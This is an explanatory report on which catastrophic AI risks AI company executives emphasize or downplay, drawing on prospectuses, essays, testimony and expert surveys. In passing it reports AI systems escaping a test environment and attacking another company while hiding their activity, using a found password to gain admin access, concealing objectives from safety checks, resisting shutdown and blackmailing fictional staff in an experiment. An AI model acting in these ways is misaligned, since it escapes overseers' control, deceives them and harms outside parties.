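# Which catastrophic risks AI executives emphasize publicly and which they downplay

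## Who speaks, which risks they mean, and how emphasis is judged

The heads of the leading AI companies have warned for years that the technology they sell could cause a catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control, or damage to a whole society. Elon Musk wrote in 2014 that AI could prove more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He cited that post in September 2026, when he, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei backed slower development, according to ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026). Altman wrote in 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", as quoted by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

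In May 2023, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis joined hundreds of researchers and public figures in signing a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Musk and Mark Zuckerberg did not sign it. The statement did not specify how AI might cause extinction, and the five men differ a good deal on that and on the dangers short of extinction.

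### The companies and their main voices

All five run frontier AI companies, that is, companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

- OpenAI, under Altman, makes ChatGPT and sells subscriptions and access to its models. It is still private. Ghaffary and Lipschultz (2026), in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI confidentially files for IPO, a week after Anthropic*, reported that it filed to go public on June 8, 2026, after a funding round that valued it at $852 billion. In August its finance chief told staff to expect a listing in 2027 or sooner, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*.
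- Anthropic, under Amodei, makes the Claude models and courts business customers above all. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. It raised $81.3 billion, a record, by the account in CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) gives its value in the headline.
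- Google DeepMind, under Hassabis, is Google's AI laboratory and builds the Gemini models. Its money comes from Google's listed parent, Alphabet, which earns most of its income from advertising.
- Meta, under Zuckerberg, owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has been a listed company since 2012, and likewise pays for its AI work out of advertising.
- xAI, under Musk, makes the Grok chatbot. It is now part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, which merged with it in February 2026 and went public in June, raising $75 billion. In July xAI took the name SpaceXAI, as Moon reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026), though ABC News was still calling Musk the head of xAI in September.

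Hassabis heads a division of Alphabet, while the other four executives speak for their whole companies, whether or not they mean to. Alphabet's investor filings represent the company rather than him, so evidence of his own views has to come from what he says and writes.

### The six risks

According to ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), doomsday scenarios generally fall into two groups: AI that comes to control people, and AI in the hands of a rogue state or a criminal. These are usually called loss of control and misuse.

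Bioweapons are the clearest case of misuse. Someone could use an AI system to help make and spread a disease, which in the worst case could kill most of the world's population. The risk depends on uplift, the added ability to cause harm that a person gains from the AI compared with other tools, such as a search engine or a textbook.

Cyberattacks can involve misuse or loss of control. In 2025 Anthropic reported a case of misuse in which hackers, very likely working for the Chinese state, used its AI against about 30 companies and government agencies. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own models had got out of a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, another AI company. ABC News reported that about 700 agents were involved and that they tried to hide their activity. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, so this case is closer to loss of control. An executive who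 warns about "cyber" may mean either risk, and the two call for different remedies.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions and nobody can reliably correct or stop them. People usually attribute it to misalignment, a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its developers intended. They usually describe it happening through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building more capable AI systems, until development moves too fast for humans to check.

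Concentration of power means a few people, companies or governments gain lasting, unaccountable power by controlling advanced AI. Job loss means AI takes over paid work faster than people can find other work. Competition between companies is the pressure on rivals to build and release AI faster than is safe. Unlike the other five risks, it causes harm only indirectly, by making them more likely. It also gives each company a reason to say that it can't slow down alone.

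People disagree about how many of these risks deserve the word "catastrophic", and the disputes are of two kinds. For loss of control, they disagree mostly about how likely it is. Sauvik Das, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told ABC News that media hype about existential risk is out of proportion to its likelihood. Peter Slattery, a research scientist at MIT, gave the scenario some credence but saw much uncertainty about whether the self-improvement loop is feasible.

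People disagree about whether job loss, concentration of power and cyberattacks are big enough to count as catastrophic risks. Scher and colleagues grant that economic upheaval, large cyberattacks, new biological weapons and AI-backed police states could bring unprecedented catastrophes, but they rank them all below an AI takeover because humanity would probably survive them. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a worldwide halt to progress toward superintelligence, and this ranking is part of its case for one. Judging risks by whether humanity would survive is also a very strict standard, which a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity wouldn't meet. On the wider definition, which includes damage to a whole society, bioweapons clearly qualify, and so does concentration of power if it lasts. A cyberattack qualifies if it takes down something like a power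 grid for long enough. Job loss is the hardest to classify, since a bad decade for office workers is a serious harm but not a catastrophe, while an economy in which most people can't earn a living might well be one.

### Weighing what a speaker says

Emphasis is the weight a speaker gives a risk. It shows in how often the speaker returns to the risk, how concretely they describe it, and where they place it in a list, since people tend to lead with what they want remembered. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns in abstract terms that autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale". As Mills reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026), the company also describes a more concrete incident that a reader can picture and check, in which a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access to a real outside system and then changed the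 settings.

The last two signs of emphasis are the probability the speaker assigns to the risk, if they give one, and whether they propose or do anything about it.

*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes two sentences from that prospectus that show how these work in practice. The sentences, on harm from the use of AI, mention cyberattacks that have already happened, then misuse "in the domain of biology", then the chance that AI will concentrate power and wealth.

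| | Cyberattacks | Biology | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Once | Once | Once |
| Place | First | Second | Third |
| Concreteness | Past attacks, with three techniques | A field of science, no scenario | Effects on society, no culprit |
| Probability | None | None | None |
| Action, elsewhere | Blocked attempts at misuse | Blocked attempts, plus stronger safeguards in the newest models | A promise to work with free societies against surveillance states |

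Anthropic's passage says that misuse in areas such as biology "could result in even greater harm", although it gives hacking a more prominent place and more concrete detail. ABC7 also describes the company tightening its newest models in biology. Cyberattacks get more detail because they have already occurred, so place and detail alone don't show which risk worries Anthropic most. Counting how often each risk is mentioned doesn't help with a passage of two sentences; it requires a whole document or, better, many documents.

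The probability row is blank, and Amodei's well-known estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance of disaster can't fill it because it covers every route to disaster at once. Nolan describes the figure as the probability that AI destroys humanity, but Scher and colleagues quote Amodei as giving the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which is broader than extinction. The estimate shows that he takes the whole subject seriously, but not how he ranks the six risks.

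When these signs disagree, actions deserve the most weight because they usually require some sacrifice. A company that blocks biology questions, for example, will turn away some paying scientists. Where a risk appears in a sentence is weaker evidence, since it requires no sacrifice and may be a lawyer's choice.

### Four things that look like downplaying

A speaker can deny a risk, call it unlikely, call it solvable, or not mention it. Listeners run these together all the time.

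On bioweapons, for example, a speaker who says that a chatbot gives a would-be attacker nothing beyond what a library gives is denying the risk, and tests of uplift could prove that speaker wrong. Someone who says that the help is real but that very few people would ever use it is making a claim about likelihood, which is much harder to refute. A third speaker may say that the danger is grave but that good filters will contain it, a position compatible with great alarm. Amodei's September 2026 plan for slower development rests on the hope that safety work can catch up, and he is clearly not downplaying the danger. Calling a risk solvable downplays it only when the speaker treats the solution as virtually complete or uses it as a reason to do nothing.

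Silence is the hardest of the four to judge. It counts as downplaying only when readers would expect a list of risks to include the missing item. For example, the two sentences from Anthropic's prospectus leave out loss of control, but that isn't evidence of downplaying, because the filing discusses it at length elsewhere. They also leave out job loss, and two sentences aren't enough to tell whether that is a meaningful omission.

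Interviews are a worse guide to what executives emphasize, because someone else picks the subject. If a host spends forty minutes asking Zuckerberg about teenagers and smart glasses, the transcript probably won't mention pathogens. A question can steer even an answer about someone's worst fear. When Altman appeared before a US Senate committee in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal read out his 2015 line about the greatest threat to humanity, suggested that he might have been thinking of jobs, and asked what his biggest nightmare was. Altman talked about jobs. He said his worst fear was that the industry would do significant harm to the world only after another witness, the scientist Gary Marcus, pointed out that he still hadn't named it. Without Marcus's remark, the exchange could have been cited as evidence that Altman worried mainly about employment.

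An executive's silence about a risk means more when they were free to choose which risks to discuss, as in a long essay on the dangers of AI, an answer to an open question such as "what worries you most?", or years of speeches.

### Where the evidence comes from

Executives come closest to a free hand in essays and posts, where they choose the topic, order, length and timing. Placement and frequency are therefore better evidence of emphasis there than anywhere else. Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026) reports that when OpenAI announced its confidential IPO filing in June 2026, Altman published a long post arguing that AI should be widely distributed and not controlled by a handful of companies or governments. The post discussed a danger that OpenAI could present itself as helping to prevent, while the risk disclosures in the filing stayed confidential.

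Testimony to a legislature combines an opening statement written by the witness with questions from the members. Lying to the US Congress is a crime, which discourages false statements but does little to stop a witness from emphasizing some risks over others. The members can also pass laws, so a witness has reason to dwell on risks for which the company already has a bill in mind.

Companies have the strictest duty to disclose risks in securities filings. A company that wants to sell shares to the US public must set out what could hurt investors, as Ortutay explains in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026). Investors can sue over omissions or errors, and US courts have even let them sue over warnings that presented as hypothetical something that had already happened. Because the safest course for lawyers is to list everything, a mention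 in a filing is weaker evidence of real worry than the same mention in an essay, and an omission is more telling. Companies must also describe each danger in terms of its risk to shareholders. Anthropic, for example, writes that its models could develop faster than its safety measures, and that this "could adversely affect our business".

The law doesn't fully determine how much a company writes about risk, though. Ortutay counts 93 pages of risk factors out of 335 in Anthropic's filing, and 38 out of more than 250 in the filing from SpaceX, which owns xAI. Both companies answer to the same regulator, so some of that gap must be choice, but it's hard to say how much because Anthropic's pages also cover data centers, computing contracts and a court fight with the Pentagon.

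The law can also keep a company from discussing risks. On June 1, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced its own draft filing in a notice that mentions market conditions and a share price not yet set, but no danger from AI. The notice cites Rule 135 of the Securities Act, which allows a company to announce a coming offering but strictly limits what else it may say. By October, Anthropic was warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

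Safety frameworks, the most technical of these sources, set out which dangerous abilities a company will test its models for and what it will do if it finds one. Regulators and outside evaluators read them closely, and in 2025 California passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish one. Because frameworks are built around tests, they favor dangers that tests can detect. Engineers can check whether a model gives useful help with a pathogen or can break into a network, but they have no comparable test for whether it will put millions of people out of work. Readers can therefore infer very little about whether a chief executive worries about job losses from a framework that omits them.

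## What company documents acknowledge, compared with expert rankings

A company's silence about a risk is easier to interpret when many companies have been checked against the same list. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) checked 200 of the world's largest listed companies against 24 AI risks from an MIT database, then compared the risks the companies acknowledged with those experts consider most severe.

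### How the experts ranked the risks

The ranking comes from a Delphi study, a survey with several rounds in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can change their answers. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts on the 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. The experts estimated how much harm each risk would do by late 2030 if companies and governments took no new measures against it.

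The experts rated five risks as the most severe: dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization (the study's name for concentration of power) and false information. They gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, and competitive dynamics 16.6 percent. They put 18 of the 24 risks above 10 percent. They estimated that five risks would stay above 10 percent even if companies and governments took cost-effective precautions: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

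These figures are less alarming than they look because the study's threshold for a catastrophe is fairly low. More than a million deaths would count, but so would more than $100 billion in losses, which a single bad hurricane can cause. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some experts may have focused on whichever kind of harm was easiest to quantify. The order within the top five doesn't mean much, since the estimated chance of severe or catastrophic harm ranges only from 49.6 percent for power centralization to 53.9 percent for dangerous capabilities.

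Loss of control isn't listed separately. The closest entry is AI misalignment, which ranked 14th of the 23 risks with usable ratings, almost level with discrimination. Experts may still share executives' concern about runaway AI, because the top-ranked category, dangerous capabilities, includes systems that can deceive people, spread copies of themselves or develop more AI, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or accident. An expert who feared loss of control could have rated either category highly. Bioweapons aren't listed separately either, but grouped with cyberattacks and autonomous weapons. The study therefore can't show whether experts fear a pandemic made with AI more than losing control of AI.

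### What 200 companies acknowledged

For *Unmitigated?*, Saeri and colleagues studied the world's 100 most valuable listed companies as of December 15, 2025, and another 100 chosen at random from the next 900. They collected 539 documents, mostly in January and February 2026, including an annual report from every company. A language model identified the risks in each relevant passage, and human reviewers checked the result for every company and every risk. The study counted any official statement recognizing that a risk exists or matters as an acknowledgement, even if the company described no response to it.

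Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk at all. The researchers estimate that 62 percent of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none. Companies mentioned discrimination most, followed by weapons and cyberattacks. Across the full list of risks, the researchers found no correlation between how severe experts thought a risk was and how many companies acknowledged it.

Companies were more likely to acknowledge a risk if experts considered their own industry vulnerable to it. Banks wrote about fraud, for example. One possible explanation is that companies report what threatens them and leave out what threatens everybody else.

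Most of these companies don't build general-purpose AI, and we wouldn't expect an oil company, for example, to discuss the concentration of power. The 13 companies in the top 100 that develop general-purpose models are more relevant.

| Risk | Experts' estimated chance of severe or catastrophic harm by 2030 | Acknowledged by, of the 100 largest companies | Acknowledged by, of the 13 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
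| Dangerous capabilities | 53.9% | 4 | 4 |
| Competitive dynamics | 53.4% | 0 | 0 |
| False information | 51.9% | 16 | 6 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 50.0% | 35 | 8 |
| Power centralization | 49.6% | 0 | 0 |
| Inequality and unemployment | 46.9% | 3 | 1 |
| Discrimination | 39.4% | 41 | 11 |
| AI misalignment | 39.3% | 2 | 2 |

Saeri and colleagues highlight that 11 of the 13 developers (85 percent) acknowledged discrimination and only 2 (15 percent) acknowledged misalignment. With so few companies, two more mentions would have doubled the figure for misalignment, but a gap of nine companies is still large. The experts rated the two risks about equally severe, so the gap doesn't show developers ignoring a grave risk in favor of a minor one. The experts also held developers primarily responsible for both.

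Only Alphabet and IBM acknowledged misalignment. The statement quoted from Alphabet is a line in Google's May 2024 safety framework, which says that protection against systems acting adversarially against humans "may require additional Framework components". Because the count is yes-or-no, this one line counts as much as a whole chapter would. Meta, the only other frontier AI company in the sample besides Alphabet, did not acknowledge misalignment.

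The figure for weapons and cyberattacks, 8 of 13 developers (62 percent), may by contrast overstate how many developers warned about their own models, because the category includes two kinds of statement. PepsiCo is in it for telling investors that hackers might use generative AI to write better malware, which is a concern about being attacked. Microsoft is in it for describing how a model could give "significant capability uplift" to someone attacking critical infrastructure, which is a concern about what AI developers themselves might release. The total also doesn't show how many developers mentioned biology.

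None of the 100 largest companies acknowledged competitive dynamics. In the full sample of 200, only Wolters Kluwer, a Dutch information company, did so, writing that "some vendors", meaning other companies, might be tempted to cut corners to stay competitive.

### Who and what the count leaves out

The 13 developers include Nvidia, Apple, Samsung and China Mobile, but only two of the five frontier AI companies. The other three, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, had no publicly traded shares when the researchers drew their sample. Altman's and Amodei's companies are therefore missing, and Musk is represented only by Tesla, which the researchers classed as a developer of specialized AI. These are the three men who publicly backed slower development in September 2026. More than nine in ten of the documents date from 2025 or earlier, so the count couldn't have captured that change anyway.

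The researchers also left out model cards, the reports developers publish about individual models. Developers often use them to describe tests for dangerous capabilities and misaligned behavior, so the count probably understates how much Alphabet and Meta have published on those risks.

They also excluded transcripts of speeches and interviews, unless a company had published them as its official position. The results are therefore evidence of what companies put in writing, and executives may talk about different things. A company's silence on a risk also does not mean that its leaders are unaware of it. Alphabet had only one line on misalignment, for example, but Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory, signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

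### Annual reports to US investors

A larger study, *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025), searched more than 30,000 annual reports that over 7,000 companies had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission for the years 2020 to 2024. The share of companies that mentioned AI among their risk factors rose from 4 percent to 43 percent. The mentions were usually short, averaging 2.7 sentences per company in 2024.

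To find out what those sentences were about, the researchers read the 2024 filings of 50 companies and sorted 444 sentences by hand. The companies were the ten largest US technology companies, including Alphabet and Meta, and 40 others chosen at random. Legal risks came up most, at about 11 sentences per filing, followed by competitive risks at 8 and risks to society at 5. The risks to society were mostly cyberattacks, fraud, privacy breaches and unreliable systems. The researchers found no mention of dangerous capabilities or of people losing their jobs to AI, and their breakdown has no category for misalignment or concentration of power.

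Companies write a good deal about competition in AI, but in their annual reports they describe the risk that rivals will move faster and take their customers, while the experts worry that competition will push every company to move too fast. When a company tells investors that it must spend heavily to keep up, it is describing the pressure that the experts ranked among the most severe risks, but presenting it as a reason to speed up.

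Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also noticed that the big technology companies tended to blame risks to society on others, such as customers who misuse a model or suppliers of faulty data. They quote Meta's warning that it may lack insight into, or control over, what third parties do with its AI. The warning is reasonable to give shareholders, especially about models Meta has released with open weights, but it leaves out Meta's own decision to release them.

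The law partly explains this pattern, because a harm that falls entirely on the public may not count as a risk to investors. Saeri and colleagues quote Alphabet and Amazon on dangerous capabilities, but those statements come from the companies' safety frameworks, not their annual reports. Someone who read only the annual reports would underestimate how much these companies say about catastrophe.

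### Anthropic's prospectus and what its people say

Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026 shows that a securities filing can cover risks that other companies leave out. It includes the sentence about AI concentrating power and wealth, a risk that none of the 200 companies acknowledged. It is also unusually specific about misalignment. Nolan quotes a passage saying that Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. If the models behaved in misaligned ways, they "could undermine that work" or introduce flaws into the training of later models. Anthropic adds that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, in part by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment may decline as a result. The company also doubts that the whole insurance industry could cover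 the damage from a catastrophic incident.

Some of this had become public a month earlier. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) reported that the draft prospectus mentioned systems that resist being shut down and the difficulty of judging a model's safety when the model is aware of being monitored.

The length of a company's risk section is a poor guide to how much it warns about AI. Mills reports that Anthropic's risk factors run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing when it went public. But the second-longest section in that comparison, at 50,400 words, belongs to Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers and isn't known for warning about human extinction. The shorter risk section in the SpaceX prospectus also covers rockets and satellites, so its length doesn't show how much the company tells investors about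 AI.

A better test is to compare Anthropic's filing with what its own people say elsewhere. Ortutay reports that in September 2026 Amodei warned that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of directing a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that in the same month Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. Hubinger added that the risk from current models was low and that the worry was superintelligence. The passages on autonomous systems that Ortutay and Nolan quote from the prospectus concern much the same danger but give no numbers or dates.

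Commentators disagree about whether this amounts to downplaying. Mills called the risk factors the wildest in the history of stock offerings. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows the industry, concluded nearly the opposite in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing. Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary technical matter and plays down the danger "quite a lot". Both can be right, because Mills was comparing Anthropic with other companies going public and Mowshowitz was comparing it with what it has said before. Mowshowitz's comparison is more useful for judging emphasis because it keeps the speaker the same and changes only the audience.

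The tone is cooler partly because this type of document is written for shareholders, not the public. For this reason, Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argued for a second kind of prospectus that would set out the risks to the public.

Anthropic's statements to investors about its plans are harder to attribute to legal style. As Mowshowitz reads them, the company won't act alone on its plan for slower development, except by embedding evaluators in the company. Its core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve that. Yet Anthropic warns investors, in a passage Ortutay quotes, that models that contribute to its research could push progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models".

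## Anthropic: Dario Amodei's list of risks and its order

Nine months before the prospectus, Amodei listed the dangers of AI under his own name and in his own order in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026). He asks readers to imagine that 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appear somewhere in the world in about 2027. This "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase that Quartz counted 12 times in the essay, represents millions of copies of a future AI system that work on their own for days or weeks and think much faster than humans. Amodei then asks what the national security adviser of a major state should fear from such a country, and gives five answers.

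### The five categories of January 2026

The shares below come from a rough word count without footnotes. The introduction and conclusion make up the rest.

- Autonomy, about a quarter of the essay. This is Amodei's name for loss of control. The country may have aims of its own, and he thinks it would have "a fairly good shot" at taking over the world if it tried.
- Misuse for destruction, a little over a sixth. The country obeys orders, and a terrorist or a disturbed loner hires some of the geniuses. Biology is "by far the area I'm most worried about", Amodei writes, because an attack could kill millions and is hard to defend against.
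- Misuse for seizing power, about a sixth. A government or company that controls the country uses it to dominate everyone else, with drone armies, mass surveillance and personalized propaganda.
- Economic disruption, a little under a fifth. The country is peaceful but does so much of the world's work that many people can't find any. Wealth may also become so concentrated that ordinary citizens lose their political influence.
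- Indirect effects, about 3 percent. Amodei uses this category for surprises that very fast progress might bring, such as risky changes to human biology or people who let an AI direct their whole lives.

Amodei puts autonomy first and gives it the most space, but that doesn't necessarily mean it worries him most. Nearly half of the autonomy section covers remedies, and much of that describes Anthropic's own research, such as training Claude on a written constitution and examining the computations inside a model. Without the remedies, each of the first four risk categories gets roughly 2,000 words. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, Kahn (2026) thought the remedies were a better reason to read the essay than the warnings.

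Amodei orders the categories by elimination, not by how much they worry him. He first considers whether AIs might rebel, then who might misuse them if they don't, and then what happens to the economy if nobody does. He discusses destruction by individuals and small groups before he discusses powerful actors seizing power, but he says that we should worry about the second "likely substantially more so."

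Amodei never says whether he fears a seizure of power more than AI that acts on its own. His language about the first is more emotional. He writes that AI-enabled authoritarianism "terrifies" him, and that refusing to sell chips and chipmaking tools to China's rulers is perhaps the most important single step available. He is more guarded about autonomy. He rejects the argument that training will inevitably make capable systems seek power, and he doesn't accept that misalignment is "even probable, from first principles". He argues that training is messy and that models pick up strange behaviors their developers didn't intend, some of which could prove both persistent and destructive. In one lab experiment, for example, Claude sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who could shut it down.

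Competition between AI companies is part of what makes the five categories of risk hard to address, although Amodei doesn't list it as one of them. He describes AI as "such a glittering prize" that civilization will find it very hard to restrain at all, with trillions of dollars a year at stake. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called this the essay's bleakest passage.

### How the list changed between 2023 and September 2026

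When Amodei testified to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, he instead sorted risks by how soon they would arrive (Amodei, 2023, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*). Short-term risks, such as bias and misinformation, came from systems that already existed or soon would. Medium-term risks were two to three years away, and the main one was misuse for large-scale destruction, especially through biology. Long-term risks came from systems that might act on their own and escape control, which at the extreme could threaten humanity. He noted that jobs didn't fit neatly into any one period because AI's effect on them would probably take a different form in each.

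Amodei asked the senators to concentrate on medium-term risks. Bloomberg News' *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) reported that he did so because these risks had the most "alarming combination of imminence and severity". He wrote that the long-term risks "might sound like science fiction", but he believed they were at least potentially real. He thought lawmakers might best approach them indirectly, by practicing on more imminent dangers.

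In September 2026, Amodei summarized the risks again in two sentences while arguing for slowing AI development. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the risks "include" losing control of AI systems, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption, and that a commercial "race to the bottom" could make them more acute.

| Risk | July 2023 testimony | January 2026 essay | September 2026 summary |
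|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Last, as a long-term risk | First of five categories | First |
| Biological misuse | Medium-term, and the main focus | Main example in the second category | Second, after cyberattacks |
| Cyberattacks | Medium-term, named alongside biology | A short passage in the second category | Second, before bioterrorism |
| Seizure of power | A sentence on the balance of power between nations | Third category | Not listed |
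| Economic disruption | Jobs mentioned, outside the three periods | Fourth category | Third |
| Indirect effects | Not listed | Fifth category | Not listed |
| Commercial race | Not listed as a risk | Discussed, but not a category | Added as something that worsens the rest |
| Bias, privacy, copyright, misinformation | First, as short-term risks | Not a category | Not listed |

Loss of control moved the most, from last to first. Part of that change follows from the 2023 scheme, which put it last because it was the most distant risk. The two to three years that Amodei called the medium term ended in July 2026, so when he wrote in September, long-term risks were starting to matter on his own earlier schedule.

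Amodei moved cyberattacks up his list during 2026. In January, he said he had given them less attention than biological risks because they were much less likely to kill people and defenders had a better chance of keeping up. By June he was putting them first. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he cited Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, as evidence that AI now posed "very real risks to cybersecurity". He thought biological risks might follow soon and serious autonomy risks might come not long after. He was again ordering risks by when he expected them to arrive, since he said in a footnote that truly severe biological risks might be much harder to manage than cyber risks.

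The most noticeable omission in September is the seizure of power, which Amodei had ranked above terrorism in January. The June essay suggests he was being brief and hadn't changed his mind. In that essay he gave the subject a whole section, warned that companies as well as governments might seize power, and proposed a ban on using fully autonomous weapons inside the United States. In September he introduced his list with the word "include" and linked to the January essay for more. In the next paragraph, he warned that if responsible companies didn't build AI, authoritarian powers could end up controlling it.

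The choice of what to keep in a short list still matters, though. Amodei had acknowledged in January that taking time to build AI safely is in "genuine tension" with the need for democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian states. The fear that China will use AI to dominate other countries is a reason to hurry, so it fits awkwardly in a summary that leads into an argument for slowing down. Loss of control and dangerous misuse fit much better.

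Amodei's position on loss of control changed. In January he called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He saw room only for a "slight moderation" by democracies, if they denied chips to their rivals. In September he wrote that companies must slow down, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if they used it to work on alignment. He still opposed a halt and wanted democracies to keep their lead.

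He gave two reasons. The first was recursive self-improvement, which he said had drastically sped up AI progress since roughly the summer. The second was the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. He argued that a more capable swarm that was about as misaligned could have caused catastrophic damage. He feared a takeover of the internet within six to twelve months, which he said might cost hundreds of billions of dollars. In January, his evidence about misaligned models had come mostly from experiments, but by September it included this attack on a real company.

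Amodei has kept to this position since. At Anthropic's stock market debut in November, he said the company would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems", according to *The making of Anthropic*.

His emphasis differed again on television. On September 13, the weekend the essay on pacing came out, Jo Ling Kent of CBS asked him whether AI could really kill us all in the near future. According to Long Yue (龙玥) in *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*, he answered by talking about people who try to make bioweapons with Anthropic's models, and said he read reports of such attempts every morning. In writing that weekend, he had put loss of control first. Bioweapons are easier to explain to a television audience, and Anthropic had published a report on attempted misuse two days before, so the answer is weak evidence of which danger he considers worse.

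### The 25 percent estimate

Amodei gave his best-known estimate of AI risk at a conference in Washington on September 17, 2025. The journalist Jim VandeHei asked him for his "p(doom)", industry slang for the probability that AI ends in disaster. Amodei said he really hated the term, but put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 percent, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025).

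Amodei didn't say how bad that was. His figure is the top of the range that Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives for him, and that range covers any catastrophic outcome. Hubinger's estimate covers only extinction, so the two can't be compared directly.

The 25 percent also may not be Amodei's current view. He gave it almost a year before the two developments that persuaded him to call for a slowdown. In the January essay he gave no figure for the overall risk or for misalignment, which he wrote had a "measurable probability" of happening. He also wrote that humanity's odds were good if people acted decisively and carefully, and in September he argued that extra time would improve those odds. Both statements imply that the danger depends on what companies and governments do next, which a single percentage doesn't show.

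Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, its head of policy at the time, also took part in the 2025 event. In the remark that Windows Central quotes, Clark compared some of the company's research to an MRI scan that could reveal a model's motivations, so that engineers could retrain the model if it thought in dangerous ways. Amodei described the same worry about loss of control, and much the same remedy, four months later. Nothing in the remark indicates that Clark ranks the risks differently from Amodei.

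### Critics who want a stronger warning

Mowshowitz, the blogger who later criticized the prospectus for playing down extinction, made a similar but milder complaint about the January essay. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, he called the essay good in many respects and consistent with what Amodei had said before, but objected to its language. He thought "autonomy" was a gentle word for a danger that could kill everyone, and that it gave readers who would rather not listen an easy excuse to ignore the danger.

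Mowshowitz also objected to the word "doomerism". Amodei uses it both for the belief that disaster is inevitable and for thinking about AI risk in a "quasi-religious way". He blames some of the "least sensible voices" of 2023 and 2024 for provoking a backlash against the whole subject, but doesn't name them. Mowshowitz considers this a slur on people who reached a gloomier conclusion by ordinary argument, and blames the backlash mainly on business and political interests.

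Amodei and Mowshowitz also disagree about why an AI might seek power. Amodei says that pessimists tacitly assume an AI "monomaniacally focused" on one narrow goal, whereas real models pick up a range of humanlike motives from their training text. Mowshowitz calls this a straw man and quotes a reply from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky says that the thought experiment about a superintelligence that wants only to make paperclips uses a single goal to keep the example simple. He argues that a system that wanted paperclips and staples, or a hundred different things, would be just as dangerous, because power helps with almost any goal.

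Yudkowsky's reply addresses Amodei's point about the number of goals, but it doesn't settle the other half of Amodei's argument, which is about whether today's training produces systems that pursue goals so relentlessly. Mowshowitz expects the humanlike complexity of current models to fade as they become more capable, while Amodei thinks people who don't build these systems are too confident about such predictions. Experiments on current models can't settle this disagreement because it is about much more powerful ones.

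Mowshowitz also objected that a country of geniuses would immediately start building something smarter than itself, so an analysis that stops at the country of geniuses misses the worst of the danger. This objection looks stronger now than it did in January. Amodei had written about AI speeding up its own development, but mainly to show how soon powerful AI might arrive and how a leading country might pull away from its rivals. In September he named the same process as his first reason for slowing down.

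The June essay didn't satisfy this group either. In *Alex Amadori's Shortform*, Amadori complained that it "gestures vaguely" at loss of control and seizures of power. Amadori works at ControlAI, an organization that wants worldwide limits on developing superintelligence, and argues that checks before release come too late. Amodei's June proposal would let the government block the deployment of a dangerous model but wouldn't stop a company from building one.

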